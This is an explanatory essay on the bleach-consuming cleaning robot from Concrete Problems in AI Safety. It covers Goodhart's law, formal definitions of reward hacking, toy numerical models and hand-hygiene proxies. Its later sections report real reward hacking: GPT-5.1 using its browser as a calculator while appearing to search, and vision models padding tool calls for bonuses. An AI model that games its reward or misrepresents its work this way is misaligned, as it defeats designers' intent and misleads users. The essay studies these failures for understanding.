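# The Bleach-Consuming Cleaning Robot as an Illustration of Goodhart's Law

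## The 2016 example and where it came from

The bleach-consuming cleaning robot is a thought experiment in AI safety, and nobody built the robot. A designer notices that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans an office well, so the designer rewards it for using bleach. The robot then uses more than the job requires, or pours the bleach down the drain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes the example in a few sentences as an illustration of Goodhart's law. That law began as an economist's remark about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to fail once people use it as a target or a means of control.

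Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Much of the public argument at the time was about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than any person. The authors thought that a useful discussion of accidents didn't need such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on with the machine learning of 2016.

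"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. Two come from giving the robot the wrong objective: negative side effects (it knocks over a vase because that way is quicker) and reward hacking, which includes the bleach example. A third, scalable oversight, concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and put aside stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. The other two arise from learning. Safe exploration means trying out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and robustness to distributional shift means coping when habits learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

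### Reward and proxy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and behaviour that earns more reward becomes more frequent. This training shapes a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Optimization is the search for the policy with the highest reward, and it is stronger when it tries more policies or more unusual ones.

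The designer's wishes enter this process only through the reward, so what the reward measures matters a great deal. The true reward is a score for what the designer wants, here a clean office. It is usually hard to measure, so the designer often uses a proxy reward, a measurable substitute, here the litres of bleach used. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. Other researchers have since defined it formally, but Amodei and colleagues describe it informally as an easy solution that "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They add that, for the system in training, a flaw in the reward is just part of how its environment works, and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other. In a real case they cite, researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to design a circuit that would keep time, and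 got a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

### The passage, clause by clause

The bleach example starts with a designer noticing that "under ordinary circumstances" the robot's success in cleaning is proportional to the rate at which it consumes supplies such as bleach. This is a stronger claim than correlation, because it means that over a shift of fixed length, a robot that does twice as much cleaning uses twice as much bleach. The two are related because cleaning up messes takes scrubbing, and scrubbing uses bleach.

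The key phrase is "ordinary circumstances", meaning those in which nobody rewards bleach use and the robot uses bleach only when there is something to clean. The robot's behaviour in these circumstances is the base policy, under which the designer saw the proxy and the goal go together. The designer has data only on this behaviour. A robot following the base policy doesn't empty bottle after bottle into a sink, so the designer has no data on how doing that would affect the state of the office.

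The designer then decides to reward the robot for using bleach. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't explain why anyone would do this, though presumably metering bleach is cheaper than paying someone to inspect the cleaning. The decision looks harmless if the designer assumes that bleach use is inherently proportional to cleaning, but the proportionality depended on how this robot had been using bleach.

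Two different failures can follow. The robot "might use more bleach than it needs" while cleaning, so the floor still gets clean but the extra bleach is at best wasted. Or it might pour the bleach down the drain and earn a high reward without cleaning the office at all. Overuse only takes more of a familiar action, but pouring bleach down the drain is not part of ordinary cleaning, so a weak search could miss it where a stronger one probably would not.

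Amodei and colleagues end the example with a puzzling phrase, writing that the robot pours bleach down the drain "in order to give the appearance of success". An appearance needs an observer, but this reward depends on bleach consumption, which a meter would record the same way in an empty building. The phrase would make sense if a supervisor counted the empty bottles and concluded that the floors were clean, in which case the robot would be fooling a person. It seems likelier that the wording is loose and that the appearance is the high meter reading itself, which a trusting designer would take for success. This interpretation also assumes less about the robot, which needs no motive to deceive. If it once spilled some bleach and earned reward for it, it could learn by trial and error to do so again.

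### Six sources of reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the fourth of six sources of reward hacking in the paper:

- Partially observed goals: the robot perceives the office imperfectly, so the designer ends up rewarding what it perceives.
- Complicated systems: the more complex the system and its available strategies, the likelier it is that some workable hack exists.
- Abstract rewards: a reward that refers to a concept may need a neural network to judge it, and odd inputs can fool such networks.
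- Goodhart's law: the objective seems highly correlated with the task, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimization.
- Feedback loops: part of the objective reinforces itself until it drowns out what the designer meant.
- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and a system that can act widely enough could tamper with it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates feedback loops with an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type. Larger type brings more clicks, and clicks count as popularity, so an ad with a brief burst of attention ends up permanently dominant. The paper calls this a special case of Goodhart's law. Clicks correlated with usefulness at first, as bleach use did with cleaning, and in both cases the correlation broke once the system optimized for the measure. The ad case is special because the correlation broke due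 to an objective that amplifies itself. The bleach robot has no such loop, since pouring away one litre does not raise the reward for the next.

The borders between the other categories are less sharp than the list suggests. The paper's best-known robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it closes its eyes. (In other versions it covers messes with something opaque, or hides from people who might tell it about new ones.) This could also count as Goodhart's law, since seeing no mess normally goes with there being none, but the paper classifies it under partially observed goals. The distinction is useful because the robot spoils its own measurement by closing its eyes, while the bleach robot's meter still accurately records how much bleach it uses, and the fault lies in the designer's choice of what to measure.

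A third robot is closer to the bleach robot. It earns reward for cleaning up messes, so it makes new messes to clean up. Its count of messes cleaned is also accurate, but the designer has again rewarded activity when the aim was a clean room. This robot probably derives from a vacuum-cleaning agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in the edition current in 2016. That agent's score is the amount of dirt it cleans up, which it can maximize by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The textbook's remedy is to reward a clean floor instead. Amodei and colleagues thank Norvig for detailed feedback but do not cite the book, so the connection is plausible but undocumented. The textbook example has no counterpart to the bleach.

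### Whose law it is

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy) that had so far kept the steadiest relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who was then an economist at the Bank of England, discusses the episode in what is evidently his own encyclopedia entry, reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have loosened such relations anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada supposedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left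 us." McIntyre (2000) repeats one explanation from an old edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*. Financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so when one kind of money is targeted, business moves into another.

Goodhart made the point at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to contain the law. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it humorously and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Decades later he told the interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data* that he was "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a variant from his 1984 book, about governments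 that rely on a regularity for control, but *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives the 1975 sentence as the law.

The version of Goodhart's law most people know came from the study of accountability. Keith Hoskin wrote in a 1996 book chapter that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and called this Goodhart's law. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, reworded Hoskin's idea as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

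Amodei and colleagues cite a 1984 printing of Goodhart's paper for a quotation that is nearly Strathern's sentence, with "metric" in place of "measure". This misattribution is common. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), a paper on training language models, attributes Strathern's sentence to Goodhart. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite both writers for it and point out that Goodhart's encyclopedia entry refers to her phrasing, which may have contributed to the confusion. Some authors do distinguish the two, as in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

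The difference between the two wordings matters somewhat for the robot example. Strathern's sentence is about a measure going bad, while Goodhart's is about a relation between two things, and he says only that it tends to collapse. The bleach example fits Goodhart's wording better. The designer notices that bleach use tracks cleaning and rewards the robot for using bleach. That relation then fails, even though the meter still measures bleach accurately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explains the example as a correlation that breaks down under strong optimization, which is also closer to Goodhart's wording than to the sentence the paper quotes.

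The robot also differs from 1970s central banking, where the authorities set the target and other people, with interests of their own, changed their behaviour in response. Goodhart connects this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy changes the behaviour on which forecasts rest. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim a "success". The stray phrase about the appearance of success would fit an institution like that, where appearances matter a good deal, better than it fits a robot with no reputation to protect.

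### How others have retold it

Colyer (2017) compresses the passage in a blog summary also titled *Concrete problems in AI safety*. He names two sources of reward hacking together, over-optimizing a single metric and accidental feedback loops, then immediately gives the bleach example, so a reader could mistake the robot for an example of a feedback loop. He correctly labels the advertising system, which follows a few lines later. He leaves out the overuse of bleach and mentions only pouring it down the drain. He also leaves out the appearance of success, which is an improvement, and writes only that pouring bleach away "becomes an effective strategy".

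Academic authors often cite the 2016 paper for a more general point. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) cites it, among other sources, for the claim that it is very hard to write a reward function that captures the intended goals in every scenario. When writers do use a robot example, they seem to choose the robot that closes its eyes more often than the one that uses bleach. Amodei and colleagues return to the closed-eyes example several times, including when they discuss remedies, and mention the bleach only once.

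## How later definitions explain the robot's failure

A toy model with a handful of invented numbers shows how bleach use can look like an excellent proxy and still produce a robot that cleans nothing. Divide the robot's shift into equal time slots, and suppose that in each slot it does one of three things:

| Action | Bleach used | Rooms cleaned | Share of slots under the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
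| Scrub | 0.1 L | 1 | 50% |
| Idle | 0 L | 0 | 49% |
| Pour bleach away | 0.3 L | 0 | 1% |

The 1% of pouring stands for accidents, such as a bottle that tips over next to a drain. The true reward is the number of rooms cleaned, and the proxy reward is the number of litres used.

Under the base policy, the robot cleans an average of 0.5 rooms and uses an average of 0.053 litres of bleach per slot. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here it is 0.0235 / (0.0556 × 0.5), or about 0.85, which most designers would be happy with in a proxy. Without the accidents, bleach use would be strictly proportional to rooms cleaned, as in the 2016 passage, and the correlation would be exactly 1.

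Now the designer rewards the robot for using bleach. Nothing the robot does in one slot affects the next, so the policy with the highest reward repeats the action that uses the most bleach, which is pouring. Bleach use rises from 0.053 to 0.3 litres per slot, and cleaning falls from 0.5 rooms to none.

Suppose the robot can also scrub heavily, using 0.2 litres of bleach to clean one room. This doesn't change its behaviour while it can still pour, because pouring uses 0.3 litres. But if it can't reach a drain, it scrubs heavily in every slot, cleaning twice as many rooms as before and using double the bleach each one needs. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the actions available to the robot determine which of the two failures in the 2016 passage occurs.

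### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can destroy its relation to the goal. The paper doesn't discuss the bleach robot, so any match between these mechanisms and the robot's failures is an inference.

The mildest kind is regressional Goodhart. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for high values of the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the model, 50 out of every 51 slots with any bleach use are scrubs, so a designer who sees bleach use should expect 0.98 cleaned rooms instead of one, which is a small error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that such errors can matter much more when the noise has a heavy tail, meaning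 that very large errors are not especially rare. If the noise has a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the highest proxy values. The robot's accidents have a similar effect, because among slots with any bleach use, the robot uses the most bleach in those where it does no cleaning.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which people observed its relation to the goal. This seems to fit overuse best. The designer has seen the robot use no bleach when it cleans no rooms and 0.1 litres when it cleans one, and a straight line through those points predicts two clean rooms from 0.2 litres. A heavy scrub that uses 0.2 litres cleans only one, because extra bleach does nothing for a room that is already clean. This could be either of two cases that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, a change in regime, where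 the relation itself differs beyond some point, or model insufficiency, where the designer's formula was too simple all along.

Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In the variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else alone, like a teacher who changes students' grades. Pouring bleach seems to fit this variant because it raises the meter reading without any scrubbing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned reward, gives a parallel example. Longer answers might tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length would then produce longer answers of no higher quality. In the robot's case, scrubbing is the common cause of higher meter readings and cleaner surfaces.

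The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's general description, an agent under an incentive finds and changes an extra cause of the measure, one that the regulator had not observed or that had always stayed constant. This describes pouring rather well, because spills were so rare that the designer could ignore them. Manheim and Garrabrant treat such cases as metric manipulation by an agent, so whether pouring counts as causal or adversarial depends on whether the robot is the designer's tool or a separate party.

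Pouring also partly fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's Law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of selection, the regulator keeps only cases where the proxy is at or above a threshold. Suppose the designer never rewards the robot and only searches the log of its ordinary work. A threshold of 0.1 litres keeps the scrubs and the spills, which together average 0.98 rooms. A threshold of 0.2 litres keeps only the spills, which average zero. The relation between bleach used and rooms cleaned fails at the top of the range even though nobody has intervened.

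The labels are most useful for deciding what to check. A designer worried about extremal failure should test what happens at higher doses of bleach, and one worried about causal failure should look for other things that could make the meter run.

### Any two policies in the wrong order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The definition applies to a proxy reward function and a true reward function, compared over a set of policies. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

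The bleach robot fails at once because switching from constant scrubbing to constant pouring raises its bleach use from 0.1 to 0.3 litres but reduces the number of rooms it cleans from one to zero.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally and the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the true reward and the proxy are an unhackable pair, provided that each policy is a fixed list of rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. They suggest that a designer can leave things out of the proxy if, together, they matter less than any single thing left in.

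Even this limited tolerance disappears once policies can involve chance. The bleach robot with no access to a drain can idle, scrub or scrub heavily. If it must always repeat one action, bleach is an unhackable proxy, because an action that uses more bleach never cleans fewer rooms. If it can instead scrub heavily with 60% probability and idle otherwise, it uses 0.12 litres per slot and cleans 0.6 rooms on average. Constant ordinary scrubbing uses 0.10 litres and cleans a whole room. The random policy scores higher on the proxy but cleans less, so bleach is now a hackable proxy.

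Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. Suppose two rewards never disagree, and take a policy that is best on both and a policy that is worst on both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale along which both rewards rise steadily. Any other policy matches one point on the scale in true reward and one point in proxy reward. If the points differ, a mixture between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which is a disagreement. The points must therefore always coincide, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. (This simple version of the argument works for the bleach model. The paper needs more geometry for robots whose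 actions affect what they face next.)

In the bleach model, the proxy is unhackable only if the robot can do nothing except idle and scrub normally. Bleach use is then exactly a tenth of a litre per clean room. Limiting the robot to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not help, because the same theorem applies to them. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

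Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even those that would never arise from optimizing the proxy, and they stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. For the drainless robot, the mixture of heavy scrubbing and idling is enough to make bleach use a hackable proxy. Yet a robot that maximizes bleach use would never settle on that mixture, since constant heavy scrubbing earns more reward and also cleans more.

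### Worse than before

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition of reward hacking should exclude rewards that nobody would seriously propose as proxies. If a designer rewarded the robot for dirt, the office would get dirtier, but it would be odd to call this reward hacking. They also think a definition should specify how low the true reward has to fall before mediocre behaviour counts as hacking. In their view, earlier definitions did neither well.

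They define a proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If the best policy for the proxy does this, the proxy is hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

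Bleach use meets the first condition, with a correlation of 0.85. The policy that maximizes bleach use cleans 0 rooms per slot, compared with 0.5 for the base policy, so bleach use is a hackable proxy. This is close to a formal version of the 2016 passage, where the designer notices the positive correlation and the drop in true reward corresponds to the office going uncleaned.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition fits overuse less well. Without a drain, the bleach-maximizing robot cleans one room per slot, which is better than the base policy, so they would not call it reward hacking. It could become hacking if the true reward also included the cost of bleach. With the accidents replaced by idling, heavy scrubbing falls below the base policy only if a litre of bleach is worth more than about 3.3 clean rooms. The 2016 passage does not require the robot to do worse than a base policy, and it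 gives overuse as an example of the same problem. Using twice as much bleach as necessary is wasteful, but most people who wanted a clean office would probably prefer that to the half-cleaned one they had before.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated environments. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive much as people do, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. Cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,400. In the other environments, the proxies also correlated with the true reward under a base policy, and optimizing them also produced worse results than the base policy did.

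Under this definition, a high correlation does not by itself show that a proxy is safe to optimize. As Liu and colleagues point out, the correlation puts no constraint on the true reward of actions that the base policy never takes. In the bleach model, removing the accidental pours, which occur in 1% of slots, raises the correlation from 0.85 to a perfect 1. But if the robot can still pour, the best policy for the proxy is still to pour in every slot. The proxy looks better because the designer has lost the only evidence against it. If accidental pours occurred in 10% of slots, with scrubbing still at 50%, the correlation would be only 0.23, which would have been a better warning.

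### How much optimization it takes

The 2016 paper says that the correlation breaks down when the objective is "being strongly optimized". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied the effect of optimization strength in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and paired each true reward with proxies that ranged from very similar to quite different. They then varied the optimization pressure from zero, where the policy acts at random, to the maximum, where the policy is the best possible one for the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the pressure increased, a result they call "common (albeit not universal)".

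Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

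The bleach model can produce the same rise and fall. One way to optimize the base policy for bleach use is to multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows with the bleach it uses, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The factor is 1 for idling, *x* for scrubbing and *x*³ for pouring, which uses three times as much bleach as scrubbing. A larger *x* means stronger optimization.

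| *x* | Bleach per slot | Share of slots spent pouring | Rooms cleaned per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.053 L | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.079 L | 5% | 0.64 |
| 2.9 | 0.100 L | 11% | 0.66 |
| 6.5 | 0.177 L | 42% | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.276 L | 88% | 0.11 |

At first the pressure mostly makes the robot scrub instead of idle, and the office gets cleaner. Cleaning peaks at about 0.66 rooms per slot, when the robot already spends a ninth of its time pouring. It falls below the base policy's level only when the robot spends more than two-fifths of its time pouring. A designer who checked at *x* = 2 would see more bleach used and more clean rooms, and might well conclude that the reward was working.

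This rise depends on where the search starts. Karwowski and colleagues start from random behaviour. A robot that scrubs, idles and pours bleach equally often cleans a third of a room per slot, and any pressure towards using more bleach lowers that rate from the start. The correlation between bleach and cleaning under this random policy is −0.19, which in their geometry is an angle of about 101 degrees. With the same actions and meter, the correlation under the base policy was 0.85.

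So "strongly" is only partly right for this example. Gradual optimization from ordinary behaviour has to go quite far before it does harm, but a search that tries each action and keeps the one that uses the most bleach arrives at pouring after a single comparison, 0.3 litres against 0.1. A robot learning by trial and error would also discover pouring fairly soon. With accidents in 1% of slots, the chance of at least one passes 50% after 69 slots. Tipping out a bottle is a very easy exploit to find, and the strength of optimization matters more when the exploit is harder to find.

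### Does consumption track the goal in the first place?

The 0.85 is an invented number, and the 2016 passage assumes that bleach use is proportional to cleaning. Hospitals have data on a similar relation. The standard measure of hand hygiene is compliance, which is how often staff clean their hands when they should. Trained observers count this, but it takes a lot of staff time, and people tend to behave better when watched. Many hospitals therefore also track how much alcohol-based hand rub they use. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* (Waligóra, Tobolewska-Kielar and Kielar, 2026) describes consumption as a common indirect proxy for hand hygiene.

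Stewardson, Attar and colleagues (2011), in *The best way to skin a cat*, tested the "common assumption" that hand-hygiene compliance and hand-rub consumption go together. They compared 65 wards at the University of Geneva Hospitals over 15 months. Compliance ranged from 38% to 90%, and consumption from 10.8 to 62 litres per 1,000 patient-days. The correlation was only 0.13 and not statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.21). Soap can't explain the weak correlation, because 99% of the hand cleaning observers recorded involved hand rub. Sampling error may explain some of it, since observers saw an average of only about 70 opportunities for hand cleaning per ward.

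Tartari, Garlasco and colleagues (2024), in *Ten years of hand hygiene excellence*, found a clearer relation between compliance and consumption among 97 hospitals that had won a hand hygiene award. Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures rank the same observations, was 0.193. Ties aside, this means that in a pair of observations, the one with higher compliance also had higher consumption about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was stronger in Europe, at 0.375. Average consumption levelled off above roughly 80–85% compliance, so it could no longer distinguish good hospitals from excellent ones, but Tartari and colleagues still consider it a valid proxy below that level. Their sample consists of unusually committed hospitals that reported their own figures, so it may not represent hospitals in general.

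*Increase in consumption of alcohol-based hand rub in German acute care hospitals* reports that some studies find a correlation on ordinary wards and others find none, and that the validity of the proxy has "not been conclusively established".

One likely reason is that hand rub consumption depends on the number of occasions for hand cleaning, while compliance is the share of those occasions on which staff clean their hands. Tartari and colleagues note that more intensive care creates more occasions. A busy ward can therefore use more hand rub than a quiet one and still miss a larger share of its occasions. Bleach consumption has the same problem, since an office with more spills needs more bleach however well the robot cleans.

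These hospitals measured consumption, but the studies did not examine what happens when someone pays staff to increase it. They are relevant only to the designer's first step, noticing that consumption correlates with success. If hand rub is any guide, the designer in the 2016 example starts with a much better proxy than many hospitals have.

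## Machines and people rewarded for what they consume

Some AI developers have rewarded consumption itself, whereas the hospitals only measured how much hand rub was used. A language model can call tools such as a web browser or an image zoom, and a developer can count the calls as easily as litres of bleach.

### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this calculator hacking and class it as a new form of reward hacking. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

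This case resembles the bleach robot fairly closely. A log of browser calls would have been accurate, like the bleach meter, but a call no longer meant that the model had looked anything up. In this case, the appearance of success also gave users a false impression.

Williams and colleagues don't describe what in training produced the behaviour, so their paper can't show that GPT-5.1 earned reward just for browsing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which hints at a different reward.

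The behaviour persisted in later models. Automated graders found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), though, reports deception of all kinds in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's production traffic, significantly less than in GPT-5.1's.

Williams and colleagues had forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate, by having the model write new replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The same method, applied to GPT-5.1, would have revealed calculator hacking before release. It seems to work better for detecting that a model misuses a tool than for predicting how often it does so.

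### Bonuses for using a tool

Researchers know the exact reward in experiments with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The tool in these experiments is usually a zoom that enlarges part of the image, and developers want the model to use it when small details matter. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) started with a model that used the zoom in about 20% of its attempts and trained it on 1,200 questions about the spatial layout of photographs. One version earned reward only for correct answers. Another also earned a bonus if it answered correctly and zoomed in at least once.

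| Training | Attempts with a zoom at the end | Spatial reasoning test | Depth perception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Reward for correct answers | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Same, plus tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Same as second row, plus encouragement of varied behaviour | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |

The bonus raised the zoom rate to 100% but added only 0.7 percentage points on the spatial test. On the depth test, the model did worse than it had before any training. The tool was of some use, since a version that never had access to it reached only 58.1% on the spatial test. But the extra zooms mostly went to the same places. Midway through training, the model with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often per question as the model without it, and its crops overlapped by almost the same amount on average (0.557 against 0.554,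 where 1 would mean the same crop every time).

The way training scores attempts helps explain why a bonus takes over so completely. The model makes several attempts at each question. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and attempts with positive scores become more likely. Once the model reliably answers a question correctly, only the bonus distinguishes one attempt from another. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, all correct, and zooms in during only one. The attempt with the zoom scores about 2.6 and the other seven about −0.4, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus.

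Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tried a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the zoom tool. They tested the models at regular intervals, with and without the tool, which let them separate calls that helped from calls that harmed. A call helps when the model answers correctly with the tool but incorrectly without it, and harms when the reverse happens.

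For Qwen2.5-VL, a model with no earlier training on this tool, the bonus increased both helpful and harmful calls compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The model zoomed in more often on questions it couldn't answer without the tool, but also on questions it could. Its success rate when zooming in on questions it couldn't otherwise answer improved only modestly. Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to use the tool, behaved much the same with or without the bonus. Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding successful corrections and discouraging harmful calls, rather than rewarding how often the model uses the tool.

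A bonus for using a tool can help when the task needs the tool. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared training that rewarded only correct answers with training that added a bonus for correct answers that used a tool. On document images that were often rotated or flipped, the bonus raised the score from 62.6 to 71.1, probably because a sideways page is hard to read until the model turns it. But on one test with high-resolution images, the bonus lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 80.3%. The model trained with the bonus did better on four of the eleven tests and worse on seven.

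Dong and colleagues also noticed that the model with the bonus often answered before using the tools, and they took this as a sign of reward hacking. A tool call made after the answer can't improve it, just as bleach poured down the drain can't clean a floor.

### How these bonuses differ from paying for bleach

All the bonuses so far required a correct answer, but the designer in the 2016 example rewards the robot for using bleach whether or not anything gets clean. If the robot in the numerical model earned reward only for bleach used in slots that ended with a clean room, pouring would earn nothing and heavy scrubbing would become its best option. The office would get clean, but the robot would still use too much bleach. A looser condition, such as a check at the end of the shift, would let the robot clean the office first and then empty the remaining bottles into the sink. A model does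 roughly the same thing when it answers first and calls its tools afterwards.

Kim and colleagues also tested a reward that comes closer to rewarding a robot for using bleach. In addition to the ordinary reward for a correct answer, it gave the model a bonus for using the tool, even when the answer was wrong. The bonus applied only while the model used the tool in less than a target share of its attempts at a question, and the model was penalized for making too many calls in one attempt. They report the same trend as with the other bonus.

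In one experiment, Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for using tools in the first stage of training and left rewards for correct answers to the original questions until the second. The model earned reward, for example, for zooming in on the right region or turning a page the right way up. When the reward was based on every tool call in an attempt, the model made calls at a very high rate, with many redundant actions. Dong and colleagues explain that any call earned reward, whether or not it was useful.

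The formula is a little less generous than that, because it rewards only the best call in each attempt. But further calls carry no penalty and might improve on the best one so far. If each zoom independently had a 30% chance of finding the right region, a model that zoomed five times would succeed 83% of the time. The redundant calls are therefore closer to using too much bleach while cleaning than to pouring it away. The model also gained little skill from them. After the second stage, this version scored 60.3 on the rotated documents, compared with 77.3 for a version whose first stage also rewarded the call that the model named in its answer.

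### Staff ranked by tokens

People can respond similarly when they are rewarded for consumption. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers commonly charge by the token, so an employer can easily see how many each person uses. In 2026, internal rankings at Meta and Amazon reportedly listed staff by the number of tokens they used. Some staff reportedly gave AI systems pointless work to raise their totals, and the rankings have since been removed.

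Token use might look like a good measure because, before anyone ranks it, an employee who has found good uses for AI probably consumes more tokens than one who has never tried it. But a ranking by token use counts pointless tasks the same way as useful ones, and pointless tasks may be easier to make large.

The parallel shows that the designer's mistake is a natural one, which even companies with great technical expertise can make. It helps much less to explain how the robot would come to pour bleach away. Employees understand what a ranking is for, and those who game it do so deliberately, perhaps for status or to protect their jobs. This is adversarial Goodhart, whereas the robot could learn the behavior just by spilling bleach accidentally and being rewarded for it.

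Employees also have reasons to work well besides the ranking, such as professional pride or a manager who reads their work. The robot has no such reasons, because its reward measures only bleach consumption. If anything, the comparison understates the problem for the robot.

### Wouldn't a capable system know what the designer meant?

A machine clever enough to clean an office may well know that nobody wants bleach poured down the drain, but the kind of training described above can still reinforce spilling it. An attempt's score depends only on its reward and the rewards of the other attempts in the group. If a robot scrubs in seven attempts and spills a bottle in the eighth, the spill scores about 2.6 and each scrub about −0.4, so spilling becomes more likely.

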